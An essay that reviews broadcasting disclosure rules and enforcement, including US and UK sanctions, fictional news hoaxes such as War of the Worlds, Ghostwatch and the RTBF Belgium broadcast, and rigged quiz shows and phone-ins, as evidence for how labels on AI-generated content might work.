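# What Broadcasting's Disclosure Rules Teach About Labeling AI-Generated Content

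## What broadcasters must disclose, and how a label could work

A disclosure, or label, is a notice that informs an audience how a producer made something, who paid for it, or whether it is real. Broadcasters have had to make disclosures for most of the history of radio and television. An American station that airs material in return for money must say so on air, and a British channel that puts a mock news bulletin into a drama must make sure that viewers do not mistake it for real news. Several legislatures, including the European Union's, have recently begun to require labels on content that artificial intelligence (AI) systems generate. Those laws are too new to have much of a record, so broadcasting's record of breaches, penalties and some research on what viewers noticed is probably the nearest thing available to a trial of mandatory labeling.

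### Why the state can hold broadcasters to such rules

In the United States, the First Amendment protects speech from government interference, and an order to air a notice is a kind of interference. The Supreme Court has tolerated more interference in broadcasting than elsewhere. *The Federal Communications Commission's (FCC's) Authority Over Broadcasters' Programming* (2025), from the Congressional Research Service, traces this tolerance to the scarcity of airwaves. In *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943), the Court accepted that limited spectrum made licensing necessary. In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), it went further and reasoned that the government may attach conditions to the privilege of broadcasting because far more people want to broadcast than there are frequencies to give out. In *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978), the Court added that broadcasts reach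 into every home and that children can easily tune in.

This latitude has limits. Restrictions on what stations air must be narrowly tailored to a substantial government interest, and the Communications Act of 1934 denies the regulator any power of censorship. Courts have read that as a ban on reviewing programs before they air, so American regulators can act on a missing disclosure only after the program has aired. The scarcity argument also applies poorly to the internet, where anyone can publish, and the Court gives online and print media stronger protection than it gives television stations.

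The practical argument, alongside the legal one, is that broadcasters are easy to find. A regulator deals with a limited number of license holders, and each has a legal person who answers for what goes out. In the United States that person is the station's licensee. The FCC's *The Public and Broadcasting* (2019), a manual for viewers, explains that the agency licenses individual stations, not networks such as CBS or NBC, except where a network owns stations itself. The licensee chooses the programs and is responsible for them, even if somebody else made them. British law puts the duty on whoever has "general control" over the programs in a service, according to the Broadcasting Code of the British regulator, Ofcom (2019).

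Recordings also help. Under a draft of Ofcom's general procedures, licenses usually require broadcasters to hand over any recordings the regulator requests. A recording shows whether a label appeared on screen, but it is much less useful for deciding whether the program needed one, because a rigged contest and an honest one can look identical on tape. The FCC's policy against deliberate distortion of the news reflects this difficulty. The agency will take up a complaint only on evidence from outside the broadcast, such as outtakes, written instructions from managers, or testimony from people with direct knowledge, so detection often depends on an insider.

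### The regulators and their sanctions

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates American stations and grants them licenses for up to eight years. Before renewing a license, it must find that the station has served the public interest, committed no serious violations, and shown no pattern of lesser ones. It can fine stations, and it can revoke a license for willful or repeated violations. The Federal Register (2025) lists the maximum fine for a broadcaster as $62,829 for each violation, or for each day of a continuing one, up to a total of $628,305 for any single act or omission. The FCC's *Enforcement Bureau Affirms Cancellation of Adjustments of Civil Monetary Penalties for Inflation* (2026) confirmed that these limits would not increase in 2026.

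An FCC fine does not bind a company by itself. The Supreme Court upheld the agency's fining procedure on June 4, 2026, in a case about telephone companies, but only for that reason. As the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains, a company may decline to pay. The Department of Justice then has five years to sue, and it must prove the whole case from scratch, before a jury if the company wants one. Until the department wins, the FCC may not hold the unpaid fine against the company in any other proceeding. The Congressional Research Service thinks more companies may now refuse to pay, though lawsuits are expensive and few firms want to defy their main regulator.

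The remaining sanction is the license, and the events of 2026 showed how awkward it is to use. In April the FCC ordered the eight stations ABC owns to apply for renewal at least two years early. ABC and its parent company, Disney, sued, and the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FCC Chairman Brendan Carr targets news outlets* (2026) records that a federal judge temporarily halted the reviews on November 25. She found that ABC was likely to prove that the agency was retaliating against programs the Trump administration disliked. She refused a broader order against future threats, as Kunzelman and Bedayn report in *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC*, and the FCC says it expects to win eventually. Although the dispute is not about labels, it matters for them because the license is the heaviest sanction behind any American disclosure rule, and a court will stop the regulator from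 using that sanction if it suspects the regulator is punishing opinions.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) regulates advertising in any medium but licenses nobody. It enforces a general ban on deceptive practices, which the FTC (2025), in a memo on its own authority, defines as a material statement, omission or practice likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably. Because the deception must be material, the ban does not cover a small untruth that would not matter to a buyer. When the agency finds deception, it can order the company to stop. It can generally seek penalties only if the company breaks that order or if someone knowingly breaks one of the agency's published trade rules, and a federal court has to impose them. *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*, in the eCFR (the continuously updated text of federal regulations), sets the maximum for breaking an order at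 $53,088 per violation. A first deception may therefore bring an advertiser only legal fees and embarrassment. Once the FTC has won a contested case before its own tribunal, however, it can also seek penalties from other companies that do the same thing while knowing of the decision.

The Independent Television Commission (ITC), which oversaw commercial television in Britain through the 1990s, could impose increasingly severe sanctions. Section 40 of the Broadcasting Act 1990, *Power to direct licensee to broadcast correction or apology or not* (1997), let it make the main commercial channels air a correction or an apology, in a form and at a time of its choosing. Section 41, *Power to impose financial penalty or shorten licence period* (1997), let it fine them or cut up to two years off their licenses. The most severe sanction was revocation, as Prosser (2001) notes in *Revised Procedure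 for the Application of Statutory Sanctions*. Shortening a license was a clever penalty because it cost the company money without taking the channel away from viewers.

Ofcom took over from the ITC at the end of 2003 and inherited its system of graduated sanctions. Ofcom's *Procedures for the consideration of statutory sanctions in breaches of broadcast licences* (2017) set the usual maximum fine for a commercial licensee at £250,000 or 5% of its qualifying revenue, whichever is greater. For a large channel, 5% of revenue can be many times the American maximum. Ofcom reserves these sanctions for breaches that are serious, deliberate, repeated or reckless, and aims to decide on them within 60 working days of recording the breach. For lesser breaches, it normally just publishes a finding, so the only penalty is publicity. Viewers must complain within 20 working days of the broadcast, under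 revised rules that RadioToday describes in *Ofcom updates broadcast licence breach procedures for radio and TV*.

Ofcom regulates the BBC's main British services under a royal charter and an agreement with the government. Its power to shorten a commercial channel's license does not apply to them. They must still follow the Broadcasting Code, and Ofcom can punish breaches under a separate process, which it reissued in July 2026 as *Procedures for the consideration of sanctions for BBC breaches of content standards*.

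### What a label can tell the audience

These agencies' rules require quite different kinds of information, and some concern staging. Ofcom's 2019 code requires that simulated news, meaning fiction in the form of a news broadcast, leave no reasonable possibility that the audience will mistake it for actual news. The broadcaster decides how to achieve this. The FCC's narrower hoax rule forbids a station from airing a report of a crime or catastrophe that it knows is false, if the report directly causes substantial public harm and the station could have foreseen that harm. If the station first airs a clear and reasonable disclaimer that the program is fiction, the harm is presumed to have been unforeseeable.

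American sponsorship identification rules require disclosure when someone pays for broadcast material or provides something of value in exchange for airing it. They cover payments to a station's employees as well as to the station. An accurate segment can still break these rules by hiding the interest behind it.

Another kind of disclosure is a notice that content is false or may mislead. In broadcasting, these notices tend to come after a program airs, when a regulator orders a correction or a statement of its findings. British law tries to prevent the problem before broadcast by prohibiting factual programs from materially misleading the audience. One way for producers to comply is to caption a scene "reconstruction."

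Arguments about AI content depend on a similar distinction. An *origin label*, such as "AI-generated", describes how content was made, not whether it misleads. A *harm label* marks content as false or possibly misleading, however it was made. A computer-generated picture of a dividing cell in a biology lesson would carry an origin label even though it deceives nobody. No origin label would apply to a genuine photograph of a flood ten years ago, but it would deceive many people if someone posted it as though it were taken this morning. Origin labels are easier to administer because a company can attach them without deciding what is true. Harm labels more directly address what most people are worried about, but someone has to judge whether the content is false or misleading. A sponsor's name is neither kind of label, because it identifies who paid.

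### Two ways a label might work

The obvious way is through the audience. A viewer has to notice the label, understand it, and then change a belief because of it. Each step loses people. Suppose, to take invented figures, that 50% of viewers notice a label, that 50% of those understand it, and that 50% of those who understand it adjust what they believe. Then the share affected is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125,

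or about 12%. Out of a thousand viewers, 875 carry on as if there had been no label. None of the three steps looks disastrous alone, which is perhaps why people who design labels tend to expect more of them.

Researchers have measured the first step most directly. *Informing Consumers about 'Hidden' Advertising* (Boerman and van Reijmersdal, 2016) reviewed 21 studies of sponsorship disclosures. In those on product placement in television and film, between 16% and 76% of viewers remembered seeing the disclosure. Memory is an imperfect measure of noticing, since people may see a label and forget it. Using those two figures for the first step and keeping the other two steps at a half gives results of 4% and 19%, so even a very visible label reaches only a minority if the later steps are weak. But 12% of an audience of eight million is about a million people, which would be plenty for some purposes.

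Three psychological effects complicate the audience route.

*Persuasion knowledge* is a viewer's recognition that a message is meant to persuade, together with the defenses this recognition triggers. People form beliefs about how advertisers and other persuaders operate, and use them to discount what they hear. A sponsor label is supposed to bring those beliefs to mind in time for viewers to apply them to the message.

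The *implied truth effect* occurs when labeling some items makes the unlabeled ones more credible. If a platform labels 30 out of 100 videos as false, viewers may reasonably assume that somebody checked the other 70. Partial labeling could then leave people more confident in the unlabeled falsehoods than they would have been with no labels.

*Continued influence* is the effect that content still has on people's judgment after they learn it is false. Someone who watches a fabricated video of a mayor taking a bribe, is told it is fake, and believes that, may still trust the mayor a little less. When this happens, a label can pass all three steps in the sum above and still leave some of the damage.

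A label might also work by influencing the producer, which does not require many attentive viewers. A news editor who would have to announce that a drug company supplied a report may drop the report, so viewers never see the label. Or the producer may fear the consequences of hiding something. Suppose a station expects to lose $50,000 by naming a sponsor and sees a one in twenty chance of being caught if it stays silent. If it cares only about money, silence pays unless exposure would cost it more than $1 million. That is well above the FCC's ceiling for a single continuing violation, so the threat to its license, or to its standing with viewers and advertisers, would have to make up the difference. Raising the chance of detection to one in five would lower the break-even point to $250,000, so a regulator with modest fines should care about who is likely to report violations.

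Producers can also respond to a disclosure rule in ways regulators did not intend. Where a disclaimer brings legal protection, as under the hoax rule, a cautious lawyer will want one on anything doubtful, and a label that appears everywhere carries little information. Other producers may move the same practice to a format or medium the rule does not cover.

The two routes partly depend on each other, since a producer who fears a label usually fears what viewers might think. But the producer is acting on a belief about viewers, and that belief may be wrong. A rule could improve an industry's practices even if almost nobody reads the labels. It could also achieve perfect compliance without changing what anyone believes.

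The same questions apply to every case, from the radio plays of the 1930s to the present AI laws. Who had to label the content, and was that the person who knew the truth about it? Who detected the breaches: the regulator, a rival, a journalist, or an insider with a grievance? How long did enforcement take, and what did it cost the offender compared with what the deception had earned? Did producers then give up the practice or only rename it? What did audiences notice or believe? Enforcement records cover most of these questions but are nearly useless for the last, which needs surveys and experiments. For several of the older cases, nobody ran any.

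## Fictional news broadcasts and their disclaimers, 1938–2006

The oldest of these cases is one of the few in which researchers questioned the audience soon afterwards. On October 30, 1938, the American network CBS aired a radio version of H. G. Wells's novel *The War of the Worlds*, performed by Orson Welles and his company, the Mercury Theatre. The play began as a dance music program, repeatedly interrupted by bulletins about explosions on Mars. Soon actors playing reporters were describing Martians destroying New Jersey. CBS announced four times that the program was a play, according to *"Jitterbugs" and "Crack-pots"* (Potter, 2003), a history based on letters in the National Archives.

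The problem was the timing of those announcements. A timeline in *Halloween Hysteria or Hoax?* puts the first in the opening minute, with Welles's prologue, and the next at 40 minutes 25 seconds, at the break for local stations. The first report of a landing came just before the tenth minute, so a listener who tuned in two minutes late could hear the entire invasion without being told it was fiction.

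### Who missed the first announcement

*The Invasion from Mars* (1940), by the Princeton psychologist Hadley Cantril, is the standard study of the broadcast. *Lessons from The 'Mars Invasion'* (1940), an article in the trade magazine *Broadcasting*, summarizes the findings on when people tuned in. CBS commissioned interviews with 920 listeners in the week after the program, and 42% said they had tuned in late, compared with 61% in a survey by the American Institute of Public Opinion. In both surveys, the latecomers were much more likely to have taken the play for news.

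In the CBS survey, 12% of the sample heard the beginning of the broadcast and still believed it, compared with 4% in the Institute's. That is about one in five of the CBS respondents who listened from the start (12% out of 58%) and one in nine of the Institute's (4% out of 35%). The article also puts this CBS group at 54 people, which is 12% of about 450, so the CBS percentages probably rest on only half of the sample.

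Of those 54, 33 said the interruption had seemed authentic. They had expected a play and thought CBS had broken into it with real bulletins, as networks had been doing for weeks during the Munich crisis. About a tenth had paid no attention to the opening announcements. The larger group poses a harder problem for label designers, because those listeners could have heard and understood the announcement but assumed it didn't cover the bulletins.

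Many listeners tuned in late that night. Welles was competing with the most popular program of the week, a comedy show with the ventriloquist Edgar Bergen that had nearly ten times as many listeners. Some of Bergen's listeners switched to Welles after the first act. Potter notes that others switched to CBS because a neighbor or relative had telephoned about the Martians. These people were already alarmed when they tuned in, so missing the announcement was only part of the reason they believed what they heard. Listeners' later accounts may also be unreliable, because newspapers had by then made the frightened ones look foolish, and having missed the beginning was a good excuse.

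### How big the panic was

Cantril estimated that six million people heard the broadcast and that perhaps 1.2 million of them felt frightened, disturbed or excited, according to the BBC's *The Halloween myth of the War of the Worlds panic*. Even on those figures, four in five listeners stayed calm. The media historian W. Joseph Campbell points out in Big Think's *Halloween's Media Myth* that Cantril never defined the three words, and that none of them means panic. Some of the excited listeners may have been enjoying the broadcast.

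The audience figure is doubtful too. Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow, writing in Slate (2013), trace it to the Institute's survey, taken six weeks after the broadcast. Cantril admitted that this survey gave an audience more than twice as large as any other measure did. The Library of Congress (2016) records that a telephone survey of 5,000 households on the night of the broadcast found about 2% listening. Telephone surveys missed the many homes without a telephone, so the true figure may lie between the two. But if the Institute's count was too high because people who had only read about the program claimed to have heard it, their answers about when they tuned in are also worthless. The CBS figure of 42% is safer, though CBS had reasons to want a reassuring survey.

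Cantril's team also interviewed 135 people at length, 100 of whom were chosen because the broadcast had upset them. Those interviews are good evidence of why people believed the play, but they can't be used to estimate how many did.

Still, the broadcast led many people to call the police. Potter reports an estimate of more than 2,000 calls to New York's police headquarters in 15 minutes, and the city manager of Trenton, New Jersey, complained that the broadcast had crippled his police department's communications for about three hours. Calling the police to check a report of an invasion is fairly sensible, but such calls can still tie up a switchboard. Historians' corrections greatly reduce the number of people thought to have been deceived, but they cast less doubt on the link between tuning in late and believing the broadcast.

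More than 600 people wrote to the FCC, and about 40% of them supported the program. Many of the rest wanted the agency to punish Welles or prevent such broadcasts, although Congress had denied it the power to censor. Kahn's *Documents of American Broadcasting* reprints a series of statements the FCC issued over the following week. The agency penalized nobody, and Welles gained a sponsor and a film contract.

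### "Ghostwatch"

On Halloween night in 1992, BBC1 showed *Ghostwatch*, a prerecorded drama presented as a live investigation of a haunted house in a London suburb. Well-known presenters played themselves, with the chat-show host Michael Parkinson in the studio and Sarah Greene, a favorite of younger viewers, at the house. Toward the end, a poltergeist attacked the family and the crew, then got into the studio.

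Steward and Zborowski, in *(G)hosting Television*, list several signs that *Ghostwatch* was fiction, including the opening graphic of Screen One, the BBC's strand for single dramas, and brief title cards naming the stars and the writer, Stephen Volk. The announcer introduced a Screen One film, but also spoke of an outside broadcast and of an unclear line between fact and fiction. These signs were not repeated for viewers who missed the opening. The program started at 9:25, directly after the news and weather and partway through programs on other channels, so viewers who switched over were likely to arrive late. At the end, the announcer laughed nervously and did not explain what had just been on. Volk has since suggested that a reassuring announcement at that point would have prevented much of the outrage.

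The nearest thing to a plain disclaimer was given by telephone. The program displayed a working phone number, and the BBC had told its ordinary switchboard staff to reassure worried callers. It badly underestimated the demand. One often-repeated figure is that 20,000 people tried to get through at the same moment. The lines jammed, which shows that disclosure on request is of little use when too many people request it at once.

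The Broadcasting Standards Council, a British complaints body that later became the Broadcasting Standards Commission, received 35 formal complaints about *Ghostwatch*. Three months later, the parents of an 18-year-old who had killed himself five days after the broadcast also complained. They believed that the program had led to his death and that the BBC had misled viewers into taking it for fact. *BBC criticised over 'Ghostwatch' drama* (Williams) reported that their legal action prompted a ruling. On June 27, 1995, almost two years and eight months after the broadcast, the Council ruled that the program was excessively frightening and the advance warning inadequate, although the BBC had advertised it as a drama. The Council accused the BBC of deliberately cultivating "a sense of menace" and said it had a duty to do more than "simply hint at the deception" (quoted in LADbible, 2024). The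 BBC has never shown *Ghostwatch* again.

Without a survey, we can't reliably estimate how many viewers *Ghostwatch* fooled. According to Mental Floss, 11 million people watched it. The 35 complaints amount to about one for every 300,000 viewers, and the 20,000 callers made up less than 0.2% of the audience. Some of those callers must have been joining in, since the presenters were inviting people to ring with their own ghost stories, and many frightened viewers presumably never called.

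### The breakup of Belgium

At 8:21 p.m. on December 13, 2006, RTBF, the public broadcaster of French-speaking Belgium, interrupted a current affairs program with a fictional news flash reporting that Flanders, the Dutch-speaking half of the country, had declared independence. François De Brigode, a familiar newsreader, presented the story from the studio, and reporters followed it up for almost two hours. As the flash began, a caption appeared that translates as "This is perhaps not a fiction", according to *Die Spaltung Belgiens als Fernsehfiktion*, a German account of the broadcast. The caption did not make clear to viewers that the story was invented. After about 34 minutes, RTBF put up a permanent banner that said "This is a fiction".

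The Belgian study center Centre Avec (2007) reports a poll in which 95% of the viewers questioned had believed the program at first. It takes the figure from a newspaper article published two days after the broadcast, and gives neither the sample size nor the question asked. A very high number is plausible because RTBF used its real newsreader and gave no notice beforehand. It is less clear how many viewers still believed the program after the banner appeared. *Bye Bye Belgium*, by ORM, a media research group at the University of Louvain, reports that many did, but gives no number. De Smedt, in *"Faire réfléchir", un bon projet médiatique*, discusses what the program taught its audience, but says these are conjectures because there had been no proper survey.

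Thirty-eight people complained to the regulator, the Conseil supérieur de l'audiovisuel (CSA). Its ruling, *Décision du 4 juillet 2007* (2007), rejected four of the five charges, including the charge that RTBF had abandoned the objectivity the law required. The CSA accepted that the confusion had shocked people, but held that freedom of expression covers material that shocks, and that punishing RTBF on that charge was not necessary in a democratic society.

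The charge that succeeded rested on RTBF's own rulebook. Since 1988 the broadcaster's internal rules had said that fiction used to inform must always appear as fiction, so as to prevent any reasonable confusion. The law obliged RTBF to have such rules, and the CSA reasoned that it was therefore obliged to follow them. The facts were hardly in dispute. Two days after the broadcast, RTBF's board had conceded that a much clearer warning should have been there from the beginning. (RTBF still sent the regulator a 77-page defense.)

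RTBF received a warning, because it had no earlier breach of this kind. It also had to read out and display a statement of the finding for 30 seconds immediately before the 7:30 evening news, three times within 90 days. The ruling took less than seven months, much quicker than the British one, but that is still a long time to wait for a correction. RTBF seems to have learned from the case. ORM found that RTBF and its Flemish counterpart, VRT, handled the announcements in a radically different way when they showed new programs in November 2010.

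### The American hoax rule

For half a century after Welles, the FCC had no specific rule against hoaxes. It had a policy on "scare announcements", but dropped it in 1985 as "regulatory overkill". It changed its mind because disc jockeys broadcast a series of hoaxes. The FCC's *Amendment of Part 73 Regarding Broadcast Hoaxes* (1992) describes music and talk stations falsely reporting that gunmen had taken a station hostage, that a volcano had erupted nearby, and that somebody had shot an employee. KSHE in St. Louis announced a nuclear attack on the United States, with a siren resembling the official emergency signal.

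The best documented of these hoaxes took place at KROQ, a station in the Los Angeles area. In June 1990, its morning hosts ran a segment that invited listeners to confess their crimes, and a caller confessed to murdering his girlfriend. The murder was invented, and the caller was a friend of the hosts, an announcer at an Arizona station whom KROQ hired shortly afterwards. The hosts hid the hoax from their managers for ten months while detectives investigated the confession. After the police discovered the hoax, the station's owner suspended the hosts and arranged for them to repay the sheriff's department. The FCC responded with a letter of admonishment, *Inquiry into Broadcast of Hoax Murder Confession over Station KROQ-FM, Pasadena California* (1991).

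The FCC could do little more than send a letter to a station that aired a hoax. Its general policies allowed it to admonish a station or take away its license, with nothing in between. It had once refused to renew a license partly because the station had faked a disc jockey's kidnapping and would not call off the hoax even when the police asked. It could fine KSHE $25,000 only because a separate law prohibits false distress signals. A specific rule against hoaxes would allow fines in other cases. The broadcasters who commented all opposed such a rule, arguing that harmful hoaxes were rare and that stations already had enough to fear from the courts and their own listeners.

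A station breaks the rule the FCC adopted in May 1992 only if all of the rule's several elements are present. *The War of the Worlds* is a convenient case to test it on.

1. **The subject.** The station must broadcast false information about a crime or a catastrophe, meaning a violent or sudden disaster that affects the public. A Martian invasion qualifies.
2. **Knowledge.** The licensee must know that the information is false. What its employees know counts against it, so hosts like KROQ's could no longer leave the owner in the clear by keeping quiet. CBS obviously knew.
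3. **Foreseeable harm.** The licensee must have been able to expect substantial public harm "with a significant degree of certainty". It may assume that the public will behave rationally, and the more unbelievable the story, the safer the station. CBS's lawyers would have made their stand here.
4. **Actual harm.** The broadcast must directly and promptly cause substantial harm, such as injury, damage to property, or the diversion of police from their work. A few calls to the police are not enough. Trenton's three hours probably would be.

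The presumption that protects programs with a clear and reasonable disclaimer applies to the third element. According to a footnote in the 1992 order, disclaimers would be reasonable if they aired at the beginning, at the end, and at least every 15 minutes in between. CBS left a gap of nearly 40 minutes, so it probably would have lost the presumption, though it could still have argued that no one would expect listeners to believe a story about Martians.

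The FCC added this protection for labeled fiction after drafting the rule. In the draft, published in *Amendment of Part 73 of the Commission's Rules Regarding Broadcast Hoaxes* (1991), the agency had promised only not to treat a disclaimer as proof that the station foresaw trouble. Commissioner James Quello had asked the agency to make sure the rule did not prevent programs like Welles's. The final rule addresses that concern by setting what is in effect a schedule for disclaimers, and a producer who follows it can be fairly confident of being protected.

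The requirement of actual harm makes enforcement depend partly on luck. Two stations could air the same fake shooting, and only the one whose listeners rang the police in large numbers would be liable. The FCC raised this problem in its draft and accepted it to protect speech. The FCC (2020) later said that it had applied the rule narrowly because of the First Amendment. The rule may influence stations more through lawyers' advice than through fines. Every spring the broadcast attorney David Oxenford warns stations about April Fools' jokes, most recently in March in *With April Fools Day Almost Upon Us, Broadcasters Beware of the FCC Hoax Rule* (Oxenford, 2026).

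The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, has tried to stretch the broadcast hoax rule to cover fake polls. In October 2026 a polling firm called Wedgewood Polls turned out to have fabricated election polls, as Rowe (2026) reports in *FCC head Brendan Carr targets broadcasters for airing false polls*. Talkers' *FCC Chair Carr Threatens Media Over "Fake Polls"* (2026) reproduces a post in which Carr advised stations to avoid "running Broadcast Hoaxes" by airing polls that broke their obligations. Airing an invented poll does not meet the rule's first two elements, because the poll is not a false report of a crime or catastrophe and a station that trusted the pollster did not know it was false. Carr also invoked the FCC's separate policy against news distortion. In a letter to Carr, TechFreedom's *"Fake Polls," News Distortion, Broadcast Hoaxes and the First Amendment* (2026), a group of scholars and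 free-speech organizations called both accusations baseless and said that he was overstating the agency's powers in order to chill reporting the administration disliked.

### The British rule

Ofcom's Rule 2.10, on simulated news, covers any subject and does not require the regulator to show that anyone came to harm or that the broadcaster could have foreseen it. A disclaimer helps to show that nobody could reasonably have taken the program for real news, but it creates no presumption of compliance, so a broadcaster can label a program and still break the rule.

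The Belgian broadcast shows how much the British and American rules differ. RTBF would have had almost no defense under the British rule, because its banner did not appear until the 35th minute. It would probably not have broken the American rule, since a declaration of independence is not a crime or catastrophe in the FCC's sense.

*Ghostwatch* fits Rule 2.10 less well because it imitated a live investigation, not a news bulletin. But Ofcom's code also requires broadcasters to make clear when a demonstration of the paranormal is for entertainment. The code's factors for judging whether material is offensive include its effect on people "who may come across it unawares", such as a viewer who switched over at 9:40.

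Producers probably find the American rule easier to follow, because they can check their compliance with a clock. Under the British rule, they have to consider what a real viewer would conclude from the newsreader, the studio and the time of day as well as the caption. The British rule comes closer to addressing the problem of listeners who heard CBS's announcement and were fooled anyway.

### When to show the label

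If disclaimers come at regular intervals and a listener tunes in at a random moment, the average wait for the next one is half the interval. With 40 minutes between disclaimers, the listener hears an average of 20 minutes of the Martian invasion story before the next one. With the FCC's 15-minute interval, the average wait is seven and a half minutes. A permanent caption eliminates the wait, but only television can carry one, and it ruins the effect for a producer who wants the audience to believe the story.

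Repeating a disclaimer does not help, however, when people take the fiction for an interruption. Like Welles, RTBF interrupted a program its audience had chosen with what appeared to be a news flash from outside it. A notice at the start of the evening's program would not clearly have applied to the flash, so the label has to be on the flash itself.

A disclosure at the end has a different weakness. It comes after people have spent the whole program believing. Welles closed by comparing the show to jumping out of a bush and saying "Boo!", but by then people had already called the police and some listeners had presumably switched off. Producers still like a late reveal. In 2025, a British documentary disclosed only in its closing moments that its presenter was AI-generated.

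The evidence against relying on an opening label is reasonably good. In two surveys, people who tuned in late were more likely to be fooled, and although both surveys have faults, it would be odd if missing the announcement had made no difference. The evidence against late labels is weaker. It consists mostly of ORM's unquantified remark about Belgian viewers. The 95% poll cannot support it, because it measured belief before the banner appeared, not the banner's effect. Nobody tested any of the three broadcasts by showing the same program to different people with the label in different places, as experimenters have since begun to do by putting warnings in front of deepfakes.

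## Rigged contests: American quiz shows and British phone-ins

A station can label a mock news bulletin as fiction and still have a program worth watching, but few people would watch a contest after hearing that the producers had already chosen the winner. The authorities therefore made little use of labels when producers were found to have rigged contests, in the United States in the 1950s and in Britain half a century later. Congress made rigging a crime. Ofcom fined the broadcasters, then required commercial television channels to hire outsiders to check their phone-ins.

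### The quiz shows

Big-money quizzes were among the most popular programs on American television in the mid-1950s. On NBC's *Twenty-One*, two contestants stood in soundproof booths and answered questions, each trying to reach 21 points. The producers soon began deciding the results. Producer Dan Enright gave one champion, Herbert Stempel, the questions and answers in advance and told him how to dress and when to mop his brow. In December 1956 he told Stempel to lose to Charles Van Doren, an instructor at Columbia University. Stempel had to get a question about an Oscar-winning film wrong, although he knew the answer was *Marty*. Another producer, Albert Freedman, coached Van Doren to hesitate and to skip the hard part of a question and come back to it. Van Doren won $129,000.

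Viewers could not see any of this, and insiders exposed it. In 1958 a standby contestant on the CBS quiz *Dotto* found a notebook of answers belonging to the reigning champion, and newspapers then reported Stempel's accusations as well. Some of the best evidence came from James Snodgrass, a *Twenty-One* contestant. Before he went on the air, he had mailed himself registered letters containing the answers, and the postmarks proved that he had them in advance.

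The producers had committed no obvious crime. No federal statute covered a fixed quiz, and it was hard to call the shows a fraud on viewers who had paid nothing. The FCC licensed stations, so it had little power over producers. Prosecutors could, however, pursue people for lying about the rigging. Van Doren and several other contestants had denied it to a New York grand jury. They pleaded guilty to a minor form of perjury in 1962 and received suspended sentences.

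In September 1960, Congress made it a crime to rig a broadcast contest with intent to deceive the audience. The law, now 47 U.S.C. 509, forbids giving a contestant secret help that settles the outcome of a supposedly genuine contest of knowledge or skill, as Freedman did for Van Doren. It also forbids persuading or bribing a contestant to hold back, as Enright did with Stempel, and any other scheme to fix the result of a contest, including one of chance. Anyone who produces, broadcasts or sponsors the program is also liable if they know about the rigging or have good reason to suspect it. The maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both.

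The law covers only contests presented as genuine, so a producer who openly announced that a contest was staged would probably fall outside it. Disclosure plays almost no other role in the law. Prosecutions under the section seem to have been extremely rare, so its deterrent effect is hard to judge.

The networks began to change before the law passed. Sponsors and outside producers had controlled much of the evening schedule. NBC and CBS dropped their big-money quizzes, took more control of programs, and had their own staff police the remaining games. But the networks had commercial reasons to take control even without the scandal. Programs were becoming too expensive for a single sponsor, and a network that ran its own schedule could sell time to several. The scandal also pushed the FTC to look harder at television commercials.

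### How the phone-ins cheated

In the British scandal, viewers paid to enter competitions by calling or texting premium-rate numbers, which cost more than ordinary numbers and earned money for the broadcaster.

GMTV, the commercial breakfast channel, hired a contractor, Opera Telecom, to handle its competition entries. Prosser (2007), in *Regulator Fines Broadcaster Following Abuse of Premium-Rate Phone Competitions*, describes how Opera picked finalists up to three hours before the lines closed, so later callers paid to enter a contest they could not win. 5RB's *2m penalty over premium-rate phone-in competitions*, a note from a barristers' chambers, explains a subtler version called the 15/5 method, in which Opera filled 15 of the 20 finalists' places by 8:30 and the last five after the lines closed at 9:00. If equal numbers of people had called before and after 8:30, and everyone had been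 eligible for the last five places, an early caller would have been seven times as likely as a late one to become a finalist.

GMTV had never properly checked what Opera was doing, which Ofcom called gross negligence. Responsibility was unclear elsewhere too. According to informitv's *Ofcom inquiry calls broadcasters on premium phone lines* (2007), an inquiry for Ofcom found too little transparency between phone companies, producers and broadcasters. Some broadcasters seemed to be in denial about their duty to deliver what viewers had paid for.

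At ITV, the main commercial network, production teams did the rigging themselves. Ofcom (2008) found that the team at *Ant & Dec's Saturday Night Takeaway* chose finalists partly for how they would come across on air and where they lived, although the rules called for random selection. The team at *Soapstar Superstar* overrode viewers' votes for songs about eight times. The last half hour of the British Comedy Awards was a recording presented as live. According to IRIS Merlin, a legal database, viewers kept paying to vote for an award that the organizers had already handed out.

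Other programs cheated because they had no winner. When no viewer with the right answer could go on the air, crew members on Five's quiz *Brainteaser* posed as winners, and Out-Law News reports that this faking went back to 2003. The Irish Times' *Fine for BBC over fake 'Blue Peter' phone-in* reports that almost 40,000 children called the BBC children's program *Blue Peter* to win a toy. A technical fault kept their calls from reaching the studio, so the staff had a visiting child pose as the winner.

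Viewers caught some errors. On *The Mint*, a late-night ITV quiz, the presenter opened an envelope and announced that the hidden animal was TUNA. Three viewers complained that the grid of letters contained no U. The answer was GECKO, and somebody had supplied the wrong envelope. But nobody at home could have caught the early selection of finalists, because losing callers learned only that somebody else had won.

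### Fines and refunds

Ofcom fined GMTV £2 million in September 2007 and ordered it to broadcast a summary of the findings three times. The fine equaled the record, set over a faked documentary, *The Connection*. According to Prosser, GMTV had taken 62 million entries over about four years and earned £63.6 million from them. The fine was about 3% of that revenue, or 3p an entry.

GMTV's fine could not have been much larger. The Media Leader's *GMTV Could Face Record Fine Over Phone-In Scandal* put the maximum at £2.8 million, 5% of GMTV's qualifying revenue. Qualifying revenue meant advertising income, so GMTV could have doubled its earnings from competitions without raising the maximum fine.

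As many as 25 million entries may have qualified for a refund. At an average of £1.03 an entry, refunds could have cost GMTV nearly £26 million, or 13 times the fine, although many callers presumably never claimed. GMTV also had a lot of future income at stake, since the competitions had brought in over a third of its gross profit, according to informitv. Its managing director and its head of competitions resigned. Ofcom would have fined GMTV more without those resignations and the refunds.

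In May 2008, Ofcom fined ITV £5.675 million. Of this, £3 million was for *Saturday Night Takeaway*, £1.2 million each for *Soapstar Superstar* and *Gameshow Marathon*, and £275,000 for repeats shown without telling viewers that the lines had closed. *Record Fine on Broadcaster* (Prosser, 2008) notes that ITV could not account for almost half of the entries to *Gameshow Marathon*. Ofcom also required the ITV companies responsible for the three named programs to broadcast its findings twice.

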